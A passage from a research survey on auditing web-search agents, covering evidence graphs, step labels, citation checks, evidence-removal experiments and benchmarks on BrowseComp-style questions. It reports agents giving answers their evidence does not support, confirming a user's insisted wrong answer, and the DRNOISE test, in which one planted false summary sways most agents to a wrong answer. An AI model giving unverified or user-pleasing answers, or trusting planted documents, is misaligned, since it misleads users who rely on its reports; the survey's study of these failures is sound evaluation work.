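Liang and colleagues studied only wrong answers. They collected 1,243 from eight open models, including GLM-5.2, Kimi-K2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and had an expert assign each run a single root cause. The most common, at 27.2%, was mismanagement of candidates, while neglect of a constraint was a separate and less common category. Agents may also have left constraints unchecked in runs assigned to other causes, because the annotators labelled the earliest error that set the run on the wrong path. If an agent chose a bad candidate and then failed to check it, the missing check would not be counted.

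## Audits that trace which evidence reaches the answer

A ledger of constraints shows what support an agent retrieved, but not whether the agent used it. An agent may look into a constraint, then drop it and reach its answer by another route. To trace this, Sang and colleagues turn each run into a graph that links each search to the later searches and the parts of the answer that drew on its results.

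### From a search log to a graph

Each search query is a node in the graph, together with the results it returned and any pages the agent opened from them. Three more nodes stand for the original question, the final answer and the model's prior knowledge. Arrows between the nodes run forward in time and come in four kinds:

- Constraint use: from the question to a query that targets one of its constraints.
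- Evidence use: from a query to a later query, or to the answer, that relies on a fact the earlier one retrieved.
- Failure response: from a search that failed or returned too little to the search the agent tried in response.
- Prior knowledge: from the prior-knowledge node to a query or answer with content that appears neither in the question nor in anything retrieved earlier.

Suppose an agent working on the rabbi question searches for Beth Israel's past rabbis and finds Feldman's name in a list. It then searches for Feldman together with Keneseth Israel and finds his biography. The question has an arrow to each query, because each query targets a constraint. The first query has an arrow to the second, because the second uses the name found in the first search, and the second query has an arrow to the answer. If the agent had put Feldman's name in its first query, that query would have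 an arrow from prior knowledge.

A program extracts the queries, detects failed searches and marks queries that explicitly mention a constraint. GPT-5.2 then labels each query, one at a time, with the earlier results it drew on. When several searches returned the same fact, the method keeps the fewest needed to explain the later query, giving priority to the most recent. The method also splits the answer into smaller pieces, such as names and dates, and draws an arrow from prior knowledge to any piece that no retrieved result supports.

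To test the method, two annotators labelled the graphs for 100 runs, and five of the researchers settled the disputed arrows. The human graphs contain 4,109 queries and 7,432 arrows. The automatic graphs built with GPT-5.2 matched them with an average F1 of 0.860, and those built with three other models scored between 0.814 and 0.846. When GPT-5.2 drew whole graphs in one go instead of step by step, for 50 of the runs, the F1 was only 0.072.

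Agreement was highest for constraint-use arrows, at 0.957, but the annotators could see the arrows that the program had already drawn. Agreement was 0.769 for evidence-use arrows, which determine the path to the answer. A single graph can therefore contain several wrong links, so averages over many runs are more trustworthy than the diagnosis of any one run.

### Three measures of how the answer is supported

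Sang and colleagues expect a good run on a parallel question to look different from a good run on a sequential one. Parallel constraints can be checked separately, so the evidence should lead straight to the answer. In a chain, each search should build on the last. They define each of their three measures separately for the two types:

| | Parallel questions | Sequential questions |
|---|---|---|
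| Shape of the answer path | Of the evidence arrows that lie on some path to the answer, the share that point directly at it | Of the same arrows, the share that lie on the longest path |
| Constraint grounding | Share of constraints used in queries that directly support the answer | Share of constraints used in queries on the longest path |
| Reliance on prior knowledge | Unsupported content in queries that directly support the answer, relative to the number of such queries | Whether the answer itself contains unsupported content |

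The combined score puts the three measures on a common scale, adds the first two and subtracts the third.

Classifying a question wrongly can give a careful run a low score. Suppose an agent runs five independent searches and each one directly supports the answer. The run's shape scores a perfect 1 on the parallel measure but 0.2 on the sequential measure, because the longest path contains only one of the five arrows.

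This could affect the BrowseComp results, because Sang and colleagues scored all 150 of their BrowseComp questions as sequential, while Ko and colleagues found 99 parallel questions in the benchmark. If some of the 150 do allow independent checks, the score would penalize agents for making them. Sang and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified questions add error.

### How well the score predicts correct answers

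The main study covers 1,350 runs, with five agents each attempting 270 questions. Three of the agents were WebSailor, MiroThinker, and Tongyi DeepResearch, and the other two were Tongyi's software running on GPT-5 and on Qwen3-32B. The number of searches varied widely between agents. On BrowseComp, Tongyi's own model made a median of 67 searches, while Qwen3-32B made a median of six with the same software.

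The researchers used AUC to measure how well the score separates correct runs from incorrect ones. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct run scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so chance gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. They calculated it separately for each of the five agents and averaged the results. The last column below shows how well a model could do using only the number of searches, the number of pages visited, the length of the log and the share of repeated queries.

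| Questions | Shape only | Shape and grounding | All three measures | Search statistics only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp, sequential (150) | 0.714 | 0.816 | 0.855 | 0.775 |
| WebWalkerQA, parallel (70) | 0.746 | 0.779 | 0.840 | 0.737 |
| DeepSearchQA, sequential (25) | 0.734 | 0.840 | 0.844 | 0.553 |
| DeepSearchQA, parallel (25) | 0.771 | 0.830 | 0.856 | 0.541 |

The combined score has an AUC between 0.840 and 0.856 on all four sets. On BrowseComp, simple search statistics alone reach 0.775, so the graph adds only 0.08. It adds about 0.3 on the DeepSearchQA sets, but they are small. The Qwen3 agent answered three of the 25 parallel questions correctly, so its AUC depends on how those three runs rank.

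Using a constraint on the path to the answer matters more than mentioning it somewhere in the run. Sang and colleagues compared their grounding measure, which is restricted to the answer's path, with a looser one that counts a constraint as covered if any query in the run mentions it. On BrowseComp, the grounding measure had an AUC of 0.764, while the looser one had 0.459, no better than chance. On WebWalkerQA, the figures were 0.680 and 0.568.

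A likely reason is that struggling agents also mention most of the constraints as they try one search after another. In the K-pop failure that Lee and colleagues describe, for example, the model looked up each clue but matched the clues to different artists. Checking which constraints appear in an agent's queries therefore reveals little about whether its answer is right. Some of the improvement may have a simpler cause. An answer with no retrieved support has no path that could contain a constraint, so its grounding is zero.

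Adding the measure of reliance on prior knowledge improved the combined score on every set, but the measure did badly on its own on DeepSearchQA. Its AUC for the parallel questions there was 0.305, so runs with more unsupported content were more often correct. The graph can show only that a name had no visible source, so researchers have to take away a model's search tools to find out what it remembers.

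Sang and colleagues also asked GPT-5.2 to read each full log and predict whether the answer was correct. Its predictions were right for 73.8% of the runs, compared with 77.6% for the graph score. The graph score had an advantage, because the researchers set its cut-off separately for each agent and question set using graded answers to other questions, while GPT-5.2 had no graded answers to work from. GPT-5.2 recognized fewer than half of the correct answers, but when it predicted that an answer was correct, it was right 84% of the time, compared with 73% for the graph score.

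### Well-organized paths to wrong answers

In the top-scoring third of BrowseComp runs, 56% of the answers were correct, compared with 8% in the bottom third, so a high score is far from a guarantee that the answer is correct.

Sang and colleagues examined 100 selected runs from the roughly 300 in which the score predicted the wrong outcome. In 68 of them the score was high but the answer was wrong, and in the other 32 the score was low but the answer was right.

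In one high-scoring failure, the Qwen3 agent linked a question's clues to Bruno Mars and his duo Silk Sonic without any evidence. It kept searching for facts about them and retrieved some that contradicted the question. The score stayed high because the searches used the question's constraints along one connected path. Among the low-scoring successes, Tongyi reached one correct answer through a series of nearly identical queries, which spread the support across many searches. A smaller group of agents answered from memory.

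The Bruno Mars case is possible because a constraint counts as grounded when a query shares enough distinctive words with it, even if the results don't confirm it. In the failed run on the rabbi question, the agent searched for Stephen Fuchs together with "Keneseth Israel". If those searches counted as support for his name, the Keneseth Israel constraint would count as grounded, although none of the results showed that he had worked there.

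The grounding measure can also miss a constraint that the evidence confirms. An agent might search only for Beth Israel's past rabbis and find a biography that gives Feldman's years at both congregations. A ledger would record support for Keneseth Israel, but the grounding measure would not count it because no query mentioned that congregation.

The AUC figures also don't show how well the score detects correct answers that are underverified. The test measures how well the score predicts correctness, so it counts those answers as successes, and a measure that rightly gave them low scores would have a lower AUC.

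### Labels for single steps

*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* examines individual steps rather than reconstructing the whole path. Each reasoning step gets one label for its purpose, such as summarizing results or planning a search, and another for whether retrieved text supports its factual content. Search results count as good evidence if they are both clear and sufficient. Three experts developed the labels on 190 annotated runs, a collection called SeekBench, and GPT-4.1-mini then applied them to 28,493 runs on seven question sets.

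Agents trained with reinforcement learning answered without reaching good evidence in 35.3% of runs, compared with 63.1% for the untrained model. The trained agents were right 31.6% of the time when they answered with good evidence and 8.4% when they answered without any. *DoGBench* attributes a figure of 76.5% to this study, more than twice the preprint's 35.3%. The higher figure may come from the later conference version or a different way of counting.

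These labels give little information about individual constraints. Each turn has a single mark for sufficiency, which doesn't show what is missing and may leave out evidence that is sufficient only when combined with an earlier page. The study's measure of recovery from poor searches also counts a correct answer as a recovery, even if the agent never found good evidence.

Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, check whether each query in an agent's log follows from the thought before it, whether the next thought uses the search results properly, and whether the final answer follows from the last thought. On HotpotQA, the agent Search-R1 scored 0.82, 0.56 and 0.77 on these three checks, so it was weakest at using what it had retrieved.

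The two studies agree fairly well where they overlap. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* gives Search-R1 a groundedness of 0.63 for steps that summarize evidence. Across the same seven question sets, Zhou and colleagues put Search-R1's use of retrieved results at 0.61. The definitions and judges differ, so the match may be partly luck. When all reasoning steps are included, no trained agent in the SeekBench study reached 0.27. Much of that drop comes from plans and from assessments of what is still missing, which may contain few facts that a page could support.

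A low score can also reflect what an agent doesn't write down. Zhou and colleagues tested a version of Search-R1 that was also rewarded during training for following a set format. It answered about as many HotpotQA questions correctly as the original, but its score for using results was only 0.24. In its logs, it often wrote the next query without discussing the results of the last one, though it may still have used them. In a separate experiment, they rewarded an agent for reasoning from its results, and its average score for using results rose from 0.61 to 0.70. Accuracy rose slightly too, from 43.1% to 44.7%.

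These three tests would not reveal a constraint the agent never considered. An agent that reads about Feldman's years at Beth Israel, describes them accurately and answers "Feldman" could pass all three without looking into Keneseth Israel.

### Errors that affect the answer

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* divides each run into spans, stretches of work with one local goal, such as finding a source or comparing candidates. The study covers 2,790 runs by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with each model tested in two kinds of agent software. A span counts as an error if the agent commits to something mistaken or unsupported, or relies on such a commitment, and this affects its route to the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses don't count. Two language models proposed the error spans for each run, and two experts reviewed them.

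The experts found errors in 97.3% of failed runs and 36.9% of successful ones. The second figure is close to the 34% of Tongyi's correct answers that the ledger marked as underverified, but the two measure different things. An agent can make an unsupported claim and find the evidence later, so the log of a fully verified answer could still contain an error span.

Errors appeared in 2.9% of the spans spent searching, 60.5% of those spent deciding between candidates and 51.8% of those spent writing the final answer. The definition of an error accounts for part of this difference, since an agent that is only searching has usually not committed to anything. Omitted constraint checks are one of 18 fault types. Runs with omitted checks were more likely to fail than runs with gaps in their evidence, although evidence gaps were more common.

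In one failed run, the agent had to find a snooker match from a description that included the year the loser turned professional. It settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final, looked up when Zhao Xintong turned professional, and treated the condition as met, even though Zhao had won that match. A measure based on query wording could easily count this constraint as covered, but an expert reading the span can see that the agent checked the wrong player.

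Automating this kind of reading is difficult. The researchers built a test from 1,000 of the runs and asked models to find the error spans. Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached an F1 of 21.9% when it read the log directly, and 54.9% with a procedure that lists the agent's claims, checks the support for each and traces which later spans depend on them. Even with the procedure, it identified the first error in only 24.1% of runs. All 1,000 runs contain at least one error, so the test doesn't measure how often a model would report an error in a run that has none.

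### Checking the answer's claims against its citations

*Mind2Web 2* (2025) ignores the log and examines only the final answer and the pages it cites. For each of its 130 tasks, the researchers wrote a tree of checks, with an average of 50 nodes. At the bottom of the tree, a model judge makes yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a cited page supports a stated price. Each node $v$ above them then has the score

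$$s(v) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if any critical check directly below it scores less than 1,} \\ \text{mean of the non-critical checks} & \text{if all critical checks pass and there are others,} \\ 1 & \text{if every check is critical and passes.} \end{cases}$$

In the rabbi question, an answer with support for only one of the two congregations would score 0 if the congregations were critical checks and 0.5 if they were non-critical. The person who writes the tree therefore decides how much a missing constraint lowers the score. The checks can also run in order, so that if an agent names the wrong paper, the judge doesn't check the author's email address.

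In mid-2025, OpenAI's deep research agent, the best of ten systems, passed every check on 28% of tasks. People passed every check on 54% of a sample of 30 tasks.

The judge's decisions appear reliable. A person reviewed 720 of them and disagreed with 35, but on a second check, the person was wrong in 27 of those cases. The researchers count seven of the remaining eight as errors by the judge, about 1% of the decisions reviewed. They rechecked only the disagreements, so their count would not include any mistakes that the judge and the person shared.

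The result shows whether a user could confirm the answer from its citations, but not whether the agent did so. The same is true of the cited-page test that Liu and colleagues used.

### The same two runs under each audit

The rabbi question shows how the audits differ. In the table, one agent answers "Feldman" after reading only about Beth Israel and never searching for Keneseth Israel. The other answers "Fuchs" after searching for both names together and treating a wedding as proof of employment. The entries are for a case in which the person or model applying the labels makes no mistakes and both answers cite the pages the agents relied on.

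| Audit | What it labels | "Feldman", Keneseth Israel never searched | "Fuchs", wedding taken as proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ko and colleagues | Each pair of candidate and constraint | Keneseth Israel unknown | Keneseth Israel not supported |
| Sang and colleagues | Queries and the links between them | Keneseth Israel not covered | Keneseth Israel probably covered |
| *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* | Each step | Answer given without good evidence | Ungrounded reasoning, and answer given without good evidence |
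| Zhou and colleagues | Links between neighbouring steps | Possibly no fault | Reasoning not supported by the results |
| *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* | Stretches of work | Commitment without a required check | Unsupported commitment |
| *Mind2Web 2* | Claims in the answer and their cited pages | No citation supports Keneseth Israel | The citation does not support Keneseth Israel |

The ledger and the tree of checks are the most direct ways to estimate how often constraints lack support, because both can test the evidence for each constraint separately. The tree's judgements have been reviewed more thoroughly, but its 130 tasks and their checks took at least 1,000 hours of human work. For the ledger, a model can split a new question into constraints without human work.

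## Experiments that change what the agent can find

Suppose an agent answers "Feldman" to the rabbi question after retrieving a biography that gives his years at both congregations. A ledger would mark every constraint as supported. But the model might have given the same answer from its training, without the biography. The log of one run doesn't show whether this is so, but running the agent again with the biography hidden can test it. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that page.

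These experiments are hard to run on the live web because researchers would have to find and hide every page that supports the answer.

### A fixed collection with labelled evidence

*BrowseComp-Plus* makes such experiments possible by replacing the web with a fixed collection of 100,195 documents. Its developers gave OpenAI's o3 model each BrowseComp question and its answer, and asked it to find a web page supporting each clue. Human annotators then marked the passages that justified each clue and searched for more pages where the evidence was insufficient. This process left 830 of the original 1,266 questions.

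To make searching difficult, the developers had GPT-4o break each question into about seven simpler queries and added pages that Google returned for them. These "hard negatives" are related to the question but are not labelled as supporting the answer. Each question has an average of 76 hard negatives and 6.1 evidence documents. About half of the evidence documents are also "gold" documents, which contain the answer.

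The developers acknowledge that some unlabelled documents may contain relevant information, so removing all the labelled evidence may still leave some supporting evidence.

Their own experiment did the opposite and supplied the evidence. GPT-4.1 correctly answered 3.9% of the questions from memory, 35.4% with the best search tool they tried, and 93.5% when they gave it all the evidence documents. Most of this model's correct answers clearly depended on evidence.

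Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, gave GPT-4o either all the evidence documents for each question or only the gold ones, leaving out those that supported only other clues. It scored 87.5% with the full set and 87.4% with the gold documents alone. The small difference is not surprising, because a model that receives only documents about the right answer has few rival candidates to rule out. But the result confirms that a model can answer about as accurately with part of the evidence missing.

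### Answering without search, and searching without evidence

*LiveBrowseComp* (2026) introduces a benchmark built on recent facts and reports three tests of whether agents find answers by searching or mainly confirm what they already know.

The first test is closed-book, meaning the model answers without search tools. Each model had four attempts at each question and got credit if any was correct. MiniMax M2.5 scored 44.5% on BrowseComp, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 20.4%.

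Allowing four attempts raises these scores. A model with an 8% chance of guessing correctly on each independent attempt would score 28% over four. With a single attempt, *BrowseComp-Plus* reports 26% for GPT-5 and 20% for o3, but less than 8% for each of the eight other models. It suggests that GPT-5 and o3 may have been trained on BrowseComp. Wherever their knowledge came from, a correct answer from these two models is weak evidence that they needed to search.

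In the second test, the agents could search the BrowseComp-Plus collection, but the researchers had removed every evidence and gold document. All six models did worse than they had without any search tools:

| Model | Closed-book | Search with supporting documents removed |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax M2.5 | 44.5% | 8.0% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 25.5% | 2.3% |
| GLM 5.1 | 23.3% | 9.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 22.5% | 7.0% |
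| GLM 5.0 | 21.3% | 7.4% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 19.7% | 2.8% |
| Average | 26.1% | 6.2% |

The researchers argue that a robust agent would discount unhelpful results and keep a plausible answer from memory. They think the misleading documents led the agents away from correct answers, and that the agents used search mainly to confirm their own guesses.

An agent could also score low on this test because it is careful. An agent that insists on evidence should decline to answer when it finds none, even if it has a good guess, and the grading instructions count a response without a definite answer as incorrect. A perfectly careful agent would therefore score close to zero. *LiveBrowseComp* does not report how many of the blocked runs ended in wrong answers and how many in abstention, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether an agent was misled or careful.

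The two conditions also used different prompts. The closed-book prompt told models to make their "best educated guess" when uncertain, while the default prompt for search agents told them to avoid unsupported speculation. The Kimi models had another search prompt. Agents that reached the limit on steps or text had to give a final answer, but they could reply that they had not found one. The prompts may therefore account for some of the fall from 26.1% to 6.2%. The two columns may also cover different questions, since DeepSeek-V4-Pro's closed-book score is 20.4% in the first test and 22.5% in this comparison.

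The missing breakdown would be valuable because almost any answer given without the supporting documents is underverified, whether it is right or wrong. The share of runs that ended in an answer would therefore be close to the underverified answer rate, with no need to label individual constraints. The published scores count only the correct answers, which are the smaller part of what we want to know.

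Evidence from other models suggests that abstention could be anything from rare to common. Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026), in *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, gave four open models passages that were on the topic of a BrowseComp-Plus question but did not contain the answer. Gemma 4 declined to answer 57.8% of the time, Qwen3.5 41.8%, gpt-oss-120b 31.9% and Nemotron 3 Nano only 0.6%. These models had no search tools, and their prompt explicitly allowed them to reply that they couldn't determine the answer, so the figures can't be carried over to the blocked runs. They do show that models can differ widely in how often they abstain when given the same kind of unhelpful text.

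An agent in the blocked condition also gets few signs that it should decline to answer. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, a model judge checked retrieved documents for text indicating that a question couldn't be answered. Even for unanswerable questions, only 13% to 22% of the documents contained such text. An agent usually has to infer from its own failed searches that the evidence is missing.

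### Where queries come from and what happens to the results

In its third test, *LiveBrowseComp* leaves the evidence in place and uses the agents' logs to trace whether each query's key information first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. More than half of every model's queries came from its own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% later in the runs.

This shows that models often base their searches on their own guesses, but an agent can guess first and still check carefully. If an agent remembers Feldman and searches for him together with Keneseth Israel, the query comes from memory, but it is also exactly the query needed to check that constraint. Whether the agent checks properly depends on what it does with the results.

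The researchers also measured how often agents used the supporting evidence they retrieved. They counted evidence as used if it appeared in the agent's reasoning or final answer within the next three rounds. The rate was 24.7% for GLM 5.1, 30.8% for MiniMax M2.5, 31.5% for Kimi-K2.5 and 32.2% for DeepSeek v3.2.

The agents probably ignored less evidence than these rates suggest. GLM 5.1 had the lowest rate of use, but it was the most accurate of the six agents that Liu, Mao and colleagues ran on the same benchmark, with 74.1% of answers correct. They also found that 20% to 29% of search steps returned only evidence the agent had already retrieved. An agent has little reason to discuss a document again when it reappears, so the measured rate of use falls if each appearance is counted separately.

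Liu, Mao and colleagues compared agents on 366 questions for which some agents retrieved a gold document and others didn't. Those that did were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Because the comparison is between agents answering the same question, differences in difficulty can't explain the gap.

Memory might still explain part of the link between retrieving the gold document and answering correctly, because a model that already knows the answer can search for it by name and so find the document. The agents chose their own searches, so this comparison is not an experiment. But in both this comparison and the evidence-removal test, agents with search tools seldom answered these questions correctly without a gold document.

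However, agents often failed even after retrieving a gold document. For five of the six agents, between 36% and 48% of failures came after the agent had retrieved at least one gold document, and for Kimi K2.6 the share was 52%. In some of these failures, the run ended without an answer, and in others, the grader rejected a correct answer because of its format.

### Replaying an agent's own mistake

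In the failed run on the rabbi question, the agent settled on Stephen Fuchs early and kept that answer despite finding no proof that he had worked at Keneseth Israel. Pagadala and colleagues tested how strongly an early mistake like this affects the final answer when the evidence stays the same.

The researchers asked four models every BrowseComp-Plus question without evidence and kept the questions each model answered wrongly, 709 across all the models. They then put the wrong answer back into the conversation as though the model had just given it, added a set of passages, and asked for a final answer. The wrong answer was hedged in one version and confident in another. In a third, the user claimed to be certain of it and asked the model to confirm it. A control version left out the wrong answer. Each model saw the same passages in every version, so only the earlier claim changed.

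The passages came in several kinds. Neutral passages were on topic but mentioned neither the correct answer nor the wrong one. Partial passages came from evidence documents that supported parts of the question without containing the answer. Complete sets drew on all the evidence documents and included the answer. The table shows how often each model repeated its earlier mistake after stating it confidently:

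| Model | Neutral passages | Partial passages | Complete set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 88.9% | 75.3% | 27.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 63.0% | 35.9% | 3.0% |
| Gemma 4 | 50.0% | 29.3% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3.5 | 37.9% | 26.2% | 2.1% |

The first column measures underverified answers almost directly, because the neutral passages never mentioned the wrong answer and so could not have supported it. All four models often repeated it anyway.

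Stating the mistake also made one model, Gemma, less likely to decline to answer when it lacked evidence. Gemma declined to answer 383 questions when it saw neutral passages and no earlier claim. With its confident mistake in the conversation, it still declined on 190 of them but repeated the mistake on 160.

With the complete evidence, three of the models almost always corrected themselves, and a confident mistake lowered their accuracy by two points at most. Nemotron's accuracy fell by 16.1 points, from 73.2% to 57.2%. When the user insisted on the wrong answer, Nemotron's accuracy fell by 32.9 points and gpt-oss-120b's by 12.6. gpt-oss-120b lost more accuracy by declining to answer than by agreeing with the user. The researchers note that refusing to confirm the user's claim could count as declining to answer, so part of this change may come from the wording of the request.

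An agent that is given the passages does not have to find them. In a separate experiment, Pagadala and colleagues had Qwen3.5 and Nemotron run their own searches and changed the results they received. This experiment used only 25 questions for Qwen3.5 and 26 for Nemotron.

In one condition, a gold document appeared at the top of the first search results, where the agent saw its title and a short preview. The agents opened a source containing the decisive passages in only 36% to 46% of these runs. Compared with unaided search, Qwen3.5's accuracy rose by 22 points and Nemotron's by 10, though Nemotron's gain could be chance in a sample of this size.

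Another condition put the decisive passages directly into the text that the agent worked from. Accuracy was 51.0 points higher for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points higher for Nemotron than with neutral passages. The 95% ranges are wide, at 35 to 66 points for Qwen3.5 and 8 to 40 points for Nemotron. Both agents could use good evidence when they had it, so an audit that blames every unsupported answer on careless reasoning would miss cases where the agent never opened the right page.

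Nemotron also searched until it reached the limit and returned no answer in 19 of its 51 runs with the decisive passages. When it gave an answer that the scoring program could read, it was right in 21 of 26 cases. Ko and colleagues' rule would not count the 19 runs with no answer as underverified, although the agent had the evidence it needed from the start.

Giving agents twenty results per search instead of five had little effect on accuracy. When the conversation contained an earlier wrong answer, the change increased the share of gold documents retrieved by 8.6 points but raised accuracy by only 0.5 points (95% range −5 to +6).

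### Planting one false document

*DRNOISE* (2026) adds a document that makes checking seem unnecessary, rather than removing evidence. The benchmark has 100 tasks, each with two sets of invented business records that lead to the same correct answer. No single record states the answer, so the agent has to combine several. Each task has one version with only the truthful records and another that adds an ordinary-looking summary that directly states a wrong answer. In both versions, the records are mixed in with the BrowseComp-Plus documents.

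One task has two parallel constraints. It asks for the supplier whose safety certification was valid at the end of March 2024 and whose three shipments that month all arrived on time. An agent can identify the supplier, Brindle Components, from a supplier directory, certificate dates and delivery records. The false summary is a short review in a trade publication, which lists Orison Fabrication as meeting both conditions. The table gives each model's average over three runs of the benchmark.

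| Model | Correct without the false summary | Correct with it | Share of previously correct tasks that switched to the planted answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 13.0% | 5.7% | 61.3% |

Adding one document lowered accuracy by 66 to 88 points for the four models that did well on the original tasks. Qwen3-32B's accuracy fell less only because it was already low. The result also doesn't depend on one agent design, since GPT-5.4's accuracy fell from 70% to 22% in a different system, MiroFlow.

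In one set of GPT-5.4 runs, the agent averaged 4.5 searches with the false summary present and 7.1 without it, and it retrieved a complete set of records on 16 tasks instead of 45. It still saw at least one truthful record on every task, so the false document did not displace all the truthful ones.

In the runs without the false summary, GPT-5.4 answered 81 tasks correctly but retrieved a complete set of records on only 45, so at least 36 correct answers came without one. The agent couldn't have answered these from memory, because the researchers wrote the records for the benchmark. It may have combined records from the two sets, or found enough to rule out the other candidates. It may also have guessed correctly from partial evidence, in which case a convincing false document would easily have changed its answer.

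When the summary was present, the agent switched to the planted answer on 68 of the 81 tasks. In ten of those runs, it had retrieved a complete set of records that contradicted the summary, which would count as an overlooked refutation in the ledger. In the other 58, it had stopped before completing either set, although some of the records it retrieved may already have contradicted the summary.

*DRNOISE* includes a simple model of how early stopping can defeat a capable agent. Suppose that disproving the false claim takes $m$ searches, each of which succeeds, and that before each one the agent stops and accepts the claim with probability $s$. Suppose also that the agent always answers correctly once it has disproved the claim. The probability that it gives the false answer is then

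$$1 - (1 - s)^m.$$

If $s$ is 0.2 and four searches are needed, the agent gives the false answer 59% of the time. Raising its search limit wouldn't help, because the agent stops before reaching it. This calculation assumes the same chance of stopping at every step, and the researchers did not estimate $s$ or $m$ from real runs.

GPT-5.4 could usually work out the right answer when it didn't have to search. Given all the records directly, it solved all 100 tasks without the false summary and 91 with it. When the search agent faced the false summary, telling it to verify what it retrieved raised its score from 12 to 28 out of 100. More specific instructions, which distinguished summaries from underlying records, raised the score to between 64 and 67, but they nearly reveal the trap.

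These effects don't measure the error rate of ordinary searches, because every task in the noisy condition contains a false summary, whereas many summaries on the real web are accurate. A person in a hurry might also trust a trade review. When the researchers rewrote the false claim as a hedged, anonymous forum post, the share of previously solved tasks on which GPT-5.4 adopted it fell from 84% to 54%.

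A planted summary could also cause a wrong answer to pass an audit based on retrieved support. If an agent retrieved the trade review but none of the records that contradict it, a ledger could correctly record both constraints as supported, and "Orison Fabrication" would count as verified.

### Changing the search service

The search service also affects what an agent can find. Selvam and Ghosh tested an agent on 100 questions, changing only the service. Its accuracy barely changed, but it saw sufficient evidence for far more of the questions with Brave than with Firecrawl.

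Much of the difference appeared before the agent opened any page. The search results alone contained sufficient evidence for 30 questions with Brave, compared with 16 each for Tavily and Firecrawl. Brave also returned more text, with a median of about 7,800 tokens per question against 2,700 for Firecrawl, which may partly explain why it did better. The agent opened pages on 65% of questions with Brave and on 81% with Firecrawl.

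The totals are similar, but the questions the agent answered correctly differed a lot between services. It answered only 10 questions correctly with all three services, but 44 with at least one. Some of this is probably ordinary variation between runs, since the researchers ran each service once, at different times of day. When Pagadala and colleagues repeated a test, Qwen3.5's accuracy went from 29% to 25%. The similar totals also don't prove that the services are equally good, because with 100 questions, the true difference between Brave and Tavily could be as large as nine points in either direction.

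Even so, the choice of questions alone cannot explain such a large difference in evidence between Brave and the other two services. Switching services could therefore change an agent's underverified answer rate while leaving its accuracy about the same.

Even with more evidence, the agent could still fail to apply every constraint. In one case, the agent was using Brave to find how many times Blake Shelton won between 2015 and 2023. One search result listed the five winning seasons in that period, but the results around it repeated his lifetime total of nine. The agent answered nine without opening any pages.

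## Benchmarks built so that partial evidence does not suffice

In those experiments, researchers changed the evidence around existing questions. Others have tried to write questions that an agent cannot answer with only part of the evidence.

That is harder than adding constraints. Suppose a question has the constraints $C_q$ and the answer $y^*$. A correct answer can show that an agent checked a particular constraint $c$ only if some other candidate satisfies all the rest:

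$$\mathrm{Ans}(C_q \setminus \{c\}) \neq \{y^*\}.$$

Without such a rival, the agent can ignore $c$ without penalty. If the rabbi question asked only about the two congregations, Stephen Fuchs would be a rival for the Keneseth Israel constraint and Joseph Krauskopf would be one for the Beth Israel constraint. Even with rivals, an agent that skips a check may still answer correctly because it finds the right person first or remembers the answer.

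Few benchmarks guarantee that, for each constraint, there is a wrong answer that meets all the others. Most try to prevent shortcuts, such as using hints in the wording or facts that the model remembers.

### Hints in the wording and links between pages

*Demystifying Deep Search* (2025) introduces WebDetective, a benchmark that removes two kinds of hint from its questions. Some multi-hop questions spell out the route to the answer, for example by asking for the husband of the stepmother of Kane Cornes's brother. Others, like those in BrowseComp, list enough attributes that only one person fits. WebDetective asks only who Kane Cornes's father is, so the agent has to work out a route.

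The researchers started with questions whose answers were one link away in Wikipedia. They removed that link and found the shortest remaining path. For Cornes, this path goes through his brother Chad, then Chad's stepmother, Nicole, to her husband, Graham. The researchers also masked names in their copy of Wikipedia so that an agent can find each page on the path only by opening the page before it.

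A Qwen3 model then tried to answer each question. A question passed only if the model failed without any evidence, succeeded with all of it, and failed whenever one piece was missing. People reviewed the questions that passed and kept 200.

The test with one piece missing is close to the requirement above, but it applies to links in a chain and depends on what one model could work out. It also doesn't ensure that the evidence proves the answer. For example, the husband of a person's brother's stepmother is probably that person's father, but brothers can have different fathers.

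The benchmark reports several scores for each of 25 models. "Sufficient knowledge" is the share of questions for which the model had all the information it needed, whether from pages or from memory. The search score also gives credit for using memory to reach the right answer in fewer steps. Two F1 scores measure how well the model turns sufficient knowledge into correct answers and how well it declines to answer when it lacks that knowledge.

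| Model | Sufficient knowledge | Search score | Use of knowledge (F1) | Refusal (F1) | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-Pro | 71.0% | 78.0% | 49.4% | 9.4% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5 | 79.0% | 80.0% | 49.6% | 8.9% | 50.5% |
| Grok-4 | 74.0% | 77.5% | 56.2% | 37.6% | 50.5% |
| Tongyi DeepResearch | 53.5% | 57.5% | 15.7% | 0.0% | 18.5% |
| Doubao-1.6-Flash | 54.5% | 57.5% | 19.5% | 54.0% | 13.5% |

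GPT-5 and Grok-4 gave the same number of correct answers, but Grok-4 was much better at recognizing when it lacked evidence. GPT-5 had insufficient knowledge on 42 questions, and its refusal score is consistent with declining to answer two of them and one other question that it could have answered.

WebDetective still allows answers from memory. If an agent misses a page, the researchers ask the model directly about the missing fact and count the knowledge as present if the model gets it right. An agent can therefore be credited with sufficient knowledge for an answer it hasn't fully verified. Even by this measure, gpt-oss-120b had sufficient knowledge on only 16% of questions but answered 24% correctly, so at least a third of its correct answers came without sufficient knowledge.

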